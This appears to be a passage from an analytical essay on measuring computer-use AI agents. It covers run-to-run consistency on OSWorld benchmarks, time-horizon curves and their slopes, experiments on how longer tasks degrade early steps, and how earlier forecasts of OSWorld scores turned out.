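The share of runs that failed fell by about 25 percentage points between the two models. About 10 points came from a drop in the share of tasks that the agent never solved, and about 15 from fewer failures on tasks that it solved only some of the time. Gains in consistency therefore probably contributed more than new abilities. If GPT-5's average was 57.6%, as in the three-run test, consistency contributed even more.

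The comparison is rough because the two tests differ in more than the model. GPT-6 Astra used a different framework and could take up to 500 steps, while GPT-5's average comes from runs of up to 100. Aggarwal and colleagues also chose their 50 tasks from 295 that don't depend on the internet. Leaving out live websites probably makes results more consistent for any agent. Running GPT-5 on the same 50 tasks would show how much of the change these differences explain.

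Some of the inconsistency comes from unclear task instructions. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state more clearly what the checking script required, the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's share rose from 61.2% to 67.3%. With the original instructions, the models had apparently guessed what the designers intended correctly in some runs and wrongly in others. A newer model could therefore be more consistent partly because it guesses better.

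Randomness in how a model chooses its words explains less. Removing it made two small models, OpenCUA and UI-TARS-1.5, more consistent, but made a small Qwen model less so. An agent's success on a task can also depend on details that a person would ignore. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 61.2% to 55.7%.

### The failures that remain on short tasks

GPT-6 Astra's remaining failures are almost all on the six tasks it never solved. On 48 of the 50 tasks, even its partial score was identical in all five runs. Retrying therefore hardly helps, and counting a task as solved if any of the five runs succeeded raises its success rate only from 87.2% to 88.0%. For GPT-5, counting any success in ten runs would raise the rate from 62.6% to about 78%. Reaching that rate in practice would require picking out a successful run whenever there is one, and an AI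 judge choosing among GPT-5's ten attempts achieved 69.9%.

Faulty tasks may account for most of these six failures. The six failures are 12% of the 50 tasks, close to the roughly 10% of OSWorld tasks in which Epoch AI found serious errors. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also share the top score on the 50 tasks, 91.6% including partial credit. Three companies' models would be unlikely to get exactly the same score unless they were mostly failing the same tasks.

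At least one of the six is solvable, though. When Aggarwal and colleagues repeated the test with a faster connection between the agent and the computer, GPT-6 Astra passed all but five tasks at least once. Repeated failure can also occur because a model misreads a sound task the same way on every attempt, as some models did in the browser-based office test.

These results cannot be extended to long tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* bases its analysis of agents' behaviour on one run per model, and Anthropic's later five-run averages don't show which tasks succeeded each time. The rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 on that benchmark could therefore come from newly solvable tasks, greater consistency or both. The rise counts against the idea that progress mainly adds short tasks to those models can solve, because Opus 5 improved on the long tasks but not on the short ones, although faulty tasks may have hidden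 some improvement on the short ones.

### Why one curve fits different kinds of risk

If an agent gets better at repairing errors as it works, its risk of failing (the hazard) should fall later in a task, which can make the length–success curve flatten out at long lengths. Ord and Hamilton concluded from such flattening that the hazard declines, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve.

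Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a constant 0.1% chance of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a constant 2% chance.

| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | Prediction if all tasks were alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 steps | 97% | 55% | 76% | 76% |
| 60 steps | 94% | 30% | 62% | 58% |
| 120 steps | 89% | 9% | 49% | 33% |
| 240 steps | 79% | 1% | 40% | 11% |

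The agent fails nearly all of the long hard tasks, so its successes at 240 steps are almost entirely on easy ones. A reader who saw only the overall success rates would wrongly conclude that the agent became less likely to fail as it went on.

Zhao's proof, mentioned earlier, shows that a logistic curve with a slope below 1 can come from a risk that falls, stays level or rises within each task, given a suitable mixture of easy and hard tasks. With a slope of exactly 1, the risk can be level or rising. Only a slope above 1 rules out a level risk, and it points to a rising one. The proof assumes that this mixture is the same at every task length.

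Repeated runs can distinguish the three possibilities because they show how much tasks differ. If the risk is level, succeeding twice on a 120-step task is as likely as succeeding once on a 240-step task, since both mean getting through 240 equally risky steps. In the example, both chances are 40%. If the risk rises within a task, two short successes are more likely than one long one, because the short runs avoid the riskier later steps. If the risk falls, the long success is more likely.

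The differences are small, so detecting them requires a lot of data. With a curve whose slope is 0.8 and tasks at the agent's 50% horizon, two runs of the same task would both succeed 33% of the time if the risk of failure fell slightly within each task, 36% if it stayed level, and 43% if it rose in proportion to the time already spent.

When Zhao applied this method to METR's software tasks, none of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling risk. On METR's original task set, the results pointed to a rising risk for all five of the strongest models. On the newer, larger set, the evidence for a rising risk depended on which tasks were included. The base analysis pointed to a rising risk for nine of ten strong models, but when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, it was none of them.

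### When a longer task makes the first steps harder

Zhao's method also assumes that a task's opening steps are as hard in a long task as in a short one. Suppose an agent completes 48-step tasks less often than 24-step tasks. The extra failures may come from errors after step 24, or the agent may make more errors in the first 24 steps because the task as a whole is larger. Scores recorded only at the end of a task usually can't show which happened, even with many runs.

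Zhao tested the assumption by giving language models chains of simple arithmetic. The model started with a given number. At each step, it multiplied its current result by one new number and added another. Each 24-step chain was identical to the first half of a 48-step chain, so any difference in accuracy on those steps had to come from the longer task.

In the first experiment, the model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when the same steps were followed by 24 more. It did worse in the longer version on 65 of the 100 chains and better on 17. The effect recurred in three more experiments, including one with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, whose accuracy on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task continued to step 96.

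Longer lists of numbers in the instructions caused much of the decline. When Qwen3-8B received the numbers for 48 steps but had to carry out only 24, its accuracy fell by 11.5 points, although the extra numbers added only 144 tokens to the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists explained about half of the effect. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set the second half as a new task, its error rate returned to about that of a short task.

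These were two fairly small models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect may be very different for computer-use agents. But the same cause could easily affect them too, because a longer office task often starts with more files, messages and rules to read, any of which could make the agent's first actions less accurate.

### What would show that recovery flattened a curve

A flatter curve is therefore weak evidence of better recovery. Suppose an old agent has a 1% chance of failure at every step of every task. Its successor has learned some programs well, which lowers the chance to 0.1% on half of the tasks and leaves the other half unchanged. Neither agent ever repairs an error. Success rises from 74% to 86% on 30-step tasks and from 4% to 38% on 318-step tasks. A logistic curve through these points becomes much flatter, with its slope falling from about 1.8 to just under 1.

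Running each task twice would show that some tasks are harder for the new agent than others. The agent would succeed in both runs on 27% of the 318-step tasks, compared with 15% if they were all equally hard for it. But repeated runs would not show whether the agent's risk of failure dropped on the improved tasks because it made fewer errors or because it corrected more of them. A newer model might also have a flatter curve because long instructions distract it less from the first step onward.

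Deciding between these explanations would take several kinds of data from the same tasks, with at least two model generations in the same set-up:

- Results for every run of every task, with about ten runs per task and more for tasks that an agent never solves. People should also confirm that each of those tasks can be completed and that its checks accept correct work.
- Tasks in a short and a long version with the same opening, such as an expense claim with four receipts and one with twelve, of which the first four are identical.
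- A record of whether the work is still correct at a fixed point, such as after the fourth receipt. Comparing the two versions there would show whether the longer task makes the opening harder.
- Runs that start from the same planted error, to measure how often each generation repairs it.

*OSWorld 2.0* does not record an agent's progress at a fixed point in a run, because its 27 or so checks all examine the final state. OSWorld-Pro comes closer, since its judge marks which subgoals the agent completed during the run, but it has no matched short and long versions of its tasks.

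Such a test need not be very expensive. An experiment the size of Zhao's, which runs each of 100 tasks eight times at each of two lengths, requires 1,600 runs per model. If each run cost as much as the average OSWorld 2.0 task, the total would be about $10,000 for GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting and about $116,000 for Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest.

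## What a shift or a flattening implies for forecasts

Two forecasters who agree that an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour may still disagree about what it can do if they assume different slopes. On METR's logistic curve, the slope determines the horizon at every other success rate, as the table shows for this agent.

| Chance of success | Task length at slope 1 | Task length at slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
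| 99% | 36 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 95% | 3 minutes | 27 seconds |
| 80% | 15 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 50% | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 20% | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| 5% | 19 hours | 135 hours |

At slope 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and the agent completes tasks four times as long as the 50% horizon one time in five. At slope 0.6, those figures are a tenth and ten times. For the same 50% horizon, an agent with a flatter curve therefore succeeds more often on long tasks and less often on short ones.

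The lower rows matter when someone can quickly check the result and discard a bad one, as with a draft presentation, and the upper rows matter when a failed attempt does damage, as with a wrong payment. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, argues that real work often needs success rates of 95% or more, and calculates that requiring 99% would cut a one-hour horizon to less than a minute. That calculation assumes a slope of about 1. The top rows are extrapolations, because METR doesn't report 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the answer.

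### What the slope does to timing

If the 50% horizon doubles every four months and the slope stays at 1, the 80% horizon reaches any given task length two doublings, or eight months, after the 50% horizon does. If the slope stays at 0.6 instead, the delay is 13 months.

If the slope changes, the horizons also grow at different rates. Over 16 months, the 50% horizon would grow 16-fold. If the slope fell from 1 to 0.6 in that time, the 80% horizon would grow only about sixfold, while the 20% horizon would grow 40-fold. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to the 50% horizon, because the 80% horizon has done so so far. That expectation is reasonable if the curve only shifts, but would be wrong if it flattens.

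Some forecasts depend directly on the 80% horizon. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) includes a central path from the group's earlier model in which AI reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks on coding tasks by the end of 2026. The matching 50% horizon would be about 12 working weeks at slope 1 and about 30 at slope 0.6. A forecaster who saw only the 50% horizon could easily misjudge whether progress was on schedule.

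A large flattening also implies, oddly, that a successor with a longer horizon does worse on the shortest tasks. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 1, and its successor has a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6. The successor would do worse on every task shorter than about seven minutes, and would fail one-minute tasks more than twice as often (3.6% against 1.6%). Models can get worse at some things, but a forecaster who sees such a curve should first check for faulty short tasks.

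### METR's horizon for computer use

In July 2025, METR compared 50% horizons across nine existing benchmarks. It estimated that the horizon for computer use as of March 2025 was about one fiftieth of those in other domains. Software tasks had a horizon of roughly 100 minutes, which implies about two minutes for computer use.

For OSWorld, unlike its software tests, METR had only overall scores, which cannot determine both a horizon and a slope. It therefore assumed the average slope from its software tasks and calculated the horizon that would produce each score. For task lengths, it divided the students' times by their success rate, 0.7236, because a task that people often fail is harder than its completion time suggests.

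METR's assumed slope of 0.6 is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the odds of success fall each time task length doubles. The odds therefore fall by a factor of 1.8 per doubling, which corresponds to a slope of 0.87 in the formula used so far. At that slope, the 80% horizon would be a fifth of the 50% horizon. Putting 0.6 into the formula without converting it would wrongly give a tenth.

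METR describes computer-use horizons as growing at a similar rate to those for software and reasoning, which doubled every two to six months. A rough calculation for OSWorld assumes that every task has the median length of 112 seconds, or 155 seconds after METR's adjustment. GPT-4's 12.24% in April 2024 then implies a horizon of 16 seconds, and the 38.1% for OpenAI's Operator agent in January 2025 implies 88 seconds, a doubling time of a little under four months. Ho gives the top score in early May 2025 as 42.5%, which implies 109 seconds and a doubling time closer to four and a half months. Higher step limits caused part of the growth, since GPT-4 could take only 15 steps.

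These estimates cannot show whether the curve shifted or flattened, because they assume a fixed slope and so treat every rise in the score as a shift. METR found that a wrong slope can also distort the growth rate. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with separate results for easy, medium and hard ones, the true slope was much steeper than the assumed one, so the estimates based on overall scores made the horizon appear to grow faster than it did.

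METR also cautions that its method can be badly wrong for horizons far from a benchmark's median task length, and it calls its uncertainty about OSWorld high. It adds that benchmark tasks are probably easier than real work. METR had too few domains with short horizons to tell whether computer use would catch up with the rest or stagnate. Horizons in other domains grew at widely different rates, doubling in about three months for a mathematics contest and 20 months for Tesla's driving software.

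### Projecting the two-minute horizon to 2026

A horizon that was two minutes in March 2025 and doubled every four months would have reached about 27 minutes by June 2026, when *OSWorld 2.0* appeared. If the slope is 1 and each task is as long as the midpoint of its length group, an agent with that horizon should complete about 55% of the benchmark's tasks that take under 45 minutes and 27% of all its tasks.

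In the published results by task length, the highest success rate was 24%, on tasks under 45 minutes, which is less than half the projected rate. But those results leave out Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest agent in the June tests. It completed 20.6% of all tasks, the rate the same curve gives for a horizon of about 18 minutes. By that measure, progress was two or three months behind the projection.

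Different evidence puts progress ahead of the forecast. Claude Fable 5, also released in June, completed 36.1% of the tasks when Anthropic later tested it on the corrected August release, which implies a horizon of about 45 minutes. It is unclear how much of the difference from Opus 4.8 comes from the model and how much from the corrected tasks, since nobody appears to have published Opus 4.8's completion rate on the same release.

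The starting horizon is also based on beginners' times, whereas *OSWorld 2.0* uses estimates for skilled users. If a skilled user needed half as long as the students, the starting horizon would be one minute and the projection for June 2026 would be 13 minutes.

The projection was right to within about a factor of two, which is good for a forecast that multiplied its starting point by 13. It is weak support for a steady trend, though, because METR's range of doubling times was wide enough to make the test easy to pass. A doubling time of six months, at one end of the range, would have given 11 minutes, and one of two months, at the other end, would have given six hours.

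### Predicting long tasks from short ones

Forecasters can also extend an agent's short-task score directly to long tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of OSWorld's tasks, which take agents about 30 steps. With a constant hazard, it should complete 15% of 318-step tasks, as in the earlier example. It completed 18.5% of *OSWorld 2.0* when it took one action per step and 20.6% when it could combine actions.

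The prediction looks successful only with this measure of length. The 318-step figure is for Claude Opus 4.7. The table applies the same formula with other measures.

| Measure of length | Long tasks relative to short ones | Predicted completion |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7's steps, one action each | 10.6 times | 15% |
| Opus 4.8's steps, one action each | 6.4 times | 32% |
| Opus 4.8's tool calls, with actions combined | 16 times | 5.5% |
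| Human time | 48 times | 0.02% |

Opus 4.8's step count gives a worse prediction than Opus 4.7's, so the close match in the first row is at least partly luck. The match is also weaker if faulty tasks cap OSWorld scores at 90%. In that case, Opus 4.8 was completing about 93% of the sound tasks, and the prediction in the first row rises from 15% to 45%.

Human time is such a poor predictor here because agents take about 16 steps per minute of human work on OSWorld but only a little over three on *OSWorld 2.0*. Agents can replace long stretches of clicking with a script, and people spend part of a long task reading and thinking. If the risk of failure depends mainly on the number of steps, each human minute of a long task carries less risk than a minute of a short one. A forecaster who assumed a constant risk per human minute would have concluded that Opus 4.8 had almost no chance of completing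 a typical *OSWorld 2.0* task.

Human time predicts success on the long tasks much better with METR's logistic curve, which falls more slowly at long lengths. Starting from 83.5% success on the short tasks, the curve predicts 9.5% on tasks 48 times as long with a slope of 1, and 15% with a slope of 0.87. With a slope of 1 and a 90% ceiling on the short tasks, it predicts 21%, almost exactly the observed 20.6%. This match is no more convincing than the first, because with several measures of length, two curves and an uncertain ceiling, some combination was likely to fit.

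These calculations also rely on hindsight. An agent's step count on long tasks is known only after it has attempted them, and by then its success rate is known too. A real forecast would have to use human time or reference steps to measure task length, with the curve chosen in advance.

### Tasks that are quick for people and hard for agents

Any forecast based on how long tasks take people assumes that longer tasks are harder for agents. This is broadly true on *OSWorld 2.0*, where the share of tasks that were hard for agents rose steadily with human time. But only 11% of tasks that take a person under half an hour were easy for agents, which is one reason Yuan and colleagues think horizon trends from software transfer only partially to computer use.

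The 11% is weaker evidence for this than it seems. It is one task out of nine, and what counted as easy depended on the average score of five models, some of them weak. A horizon-based view would also predict few easy tasks in this group. GPT-5.5's results fit a 50% horizon of about 11 minutes, so it would succeed less than half the time on a 25-minute task.

The stronger evidence is why some short tasks were hard. An agent that became more careful or better at planning would still miss a pop-up that moves between its screenshot and its click. Long tasks can also be only somewhat harder than short ones, as in the video question-answering tests METR examined. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos of under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add many steps to answering the question, and left these tests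 out of its main comparison because video length did so little to predict success.

Tasks that an agent fails at every length affect forecasts in the same way as faulty tasks. Suppose they make up 10% of someone's work, and the agent follows a curve with a slope of 1 on the other 90%. The 80% horizon would then be about a sixth of the 50% horizon, instead of the quarter it would be without those tasks. There would be no 95% horizon, because the agent would fail at least one task in ten however short the tasks were. Extrapolating a doubling time would still give a date for 95% reliability, but the true date would depend on when agents learned to handle moving screens, which can't be predicted from the trend in horizons.

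### How earlier forecasts turned out

Since late 2024, forecasters have predicted OSWorld scores for specific dates. The first large set of predictions came from a survey of 421 respondents that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). In April 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI development, predicted scores for two dates. Ho added a prediction in May. The forecasting platform Metaculus collected estimates for its question *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024), and the table gives the median from June 2025.

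| Forecast | Predicted score | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey (median) | 60% | End of 2025 | 72.6% |
| AI Futures Project | 65% | August 2025 | 45% in July, about 62% in late September |
| Ho | Above 85% | End of 2025 | 72.6% |
| Metaculus (median) | 72.3% | End of 2025 | 72.6% |
| AI Futures Project | 80% | Early 2026 | 83.5% in May 2026 |

The survey's respondents were too cautious, although they expected the score to more than double from 24.5%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that some thought OSWorld would depend on visual skills that language models lacked, but that agents can do much of the benchmark without using the graphical interface. These respondents may therefore have been right about vision and still wrong about the score. The respondents as a group were not overconfident, since 86% of their 127 valid 80%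 intervals contained the outcome, though this count may predate a correction to the final score.

How accurate the forecasts look depends on which score counts as the outcome. Epoch AI first gave the result as 66.3%, the same as Anthropic's own score for Claude Opus 4.5, and later raised it to 72.6%. The question allowed any method, including frameworks that combine several attempts, according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, a prediction market on the same question. With 66.3% as the outcome, the survey's median would have been six points too low and the Metaculus median six points too high. The Metaculus figure came from only 11 forecasters, so its near-perfect match with the corrected result is not strong evidence of skill.

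At first, the forecast for August 2025 seemed far too high. In mid-July, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) gave the best score as 45.2%, 20 points below the forecast, and suggested that the scenario's timeline might need to double in length. Less than three months later, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reported 70% for an agent built on GPT-5 that chose among ten attempts. Progress had come in jumps, so a check just before a new release made the trend look much slower than it was. Part of the increase may also have come from the repaired benchmark, which replaced the original between the two checks.

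The 80% score came about a month later than forecast, if "early 2026" ran to the end of April. *AI 2027* had also described the agent with that score as bad at even simple long tasks and in need of close management. That description was at least as accurate as the score forecast, since Opus 4.8 completed only about a fifth of *OSWorld 2.0*. AI Futures Project estimated that progress across all its measurable predictions for 2025, including those outside computer use, had run at about 65% of the forecast pace.

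### How the slope changed a forecast for 2025

One extrapolation from mid-2025 shows how these forecasts relied on an unstated assumption about the slope. The best agents completed about 45% of OSWorld, and 45% of a sample of its tasks needed no more than about 27 actions. If the length that agents could handle doubled every three months, it would reach about 100 actions by the end of the year, enough to cover roughly 80% of tasks.

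This argument assumes an agent can do every task up to some length and none beyond it, so its success rate drops vertically at that length. If the curve is gradual, quadrupling the horizon adds less, because the agent still fails some of the tasks between the old horizon and the new one. If all the tasks were the same length, the predictions would be as follows.

| Assumed slope | Predicted score at the end of 2025 |
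|---|---|
| 1 | 77% |
| 0.87 (METR's assumption) | 73% |
| 0.6 | 65% |

The outcome of 72.6% is closest to the prediction based on METR's assumed slope, but it doesn't confirm that slope. A doubling time of four months instead of three would lower each prediction by several points, and the repaired benchmark and the use of multiple attempts probably raised the real score. The table shows that a forecaster could predict the growth of the horizon correctly and still be 12 points too high or too low by assuming the wrong slope.

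All of these forecasts predicted a single average over short tasks, so even an exact forecast would not have shown how often agents would finish hour-long tasks.

### What a forecaster should ask to see

Forecasters too would benefit most if laboratories published the result of every run, together with each task's human time or reference step count. The next best option is to publish the 20%, 50% and 80% horizons with their uncertainty and the tasks used to estimate each one. Horizons outside the tested range of task lengths should carry little weight. METR warns that its estimates are unreliable above 16 hours with its current software tasks.

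Benchmarks would also need more tasks. On tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent should succeed 20% of the time if the slope is 1 and 30% if the slope is 0.6. Telling these apart reliably would take roughly 130 tasks near that length, even if the 50% horizon were known exactly. Each length group in *OSWorld 2.0* has 17 to 25 tasks. Repeating the same tasks would reduce the noise from individual runs but not show whether other tasks of that length are equally hard.

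A comparison between two models should use the same benchmark release, step limit and number of attempts, and should report binary completion as well as partial scores. The human times should come from one kind of user. The comparison should also list the tasks that no model completes, so that readers can judge the benchmark's ceiling.

Forecasters could make their predictions easier to test by giving success rates at fixed task lengths instead of a single horizon. For example, someone who expects the horizon to shift from one hour to four hours at slope 1 would predict 94% success on 15-minute tasks, 80% on one-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks. Someone who expects the same shift but with the slope falling to 0.6 would predict 84%, 70% and 30%. Both forecasts put 50% success at four hours, so only results at other lengths could show which was right.
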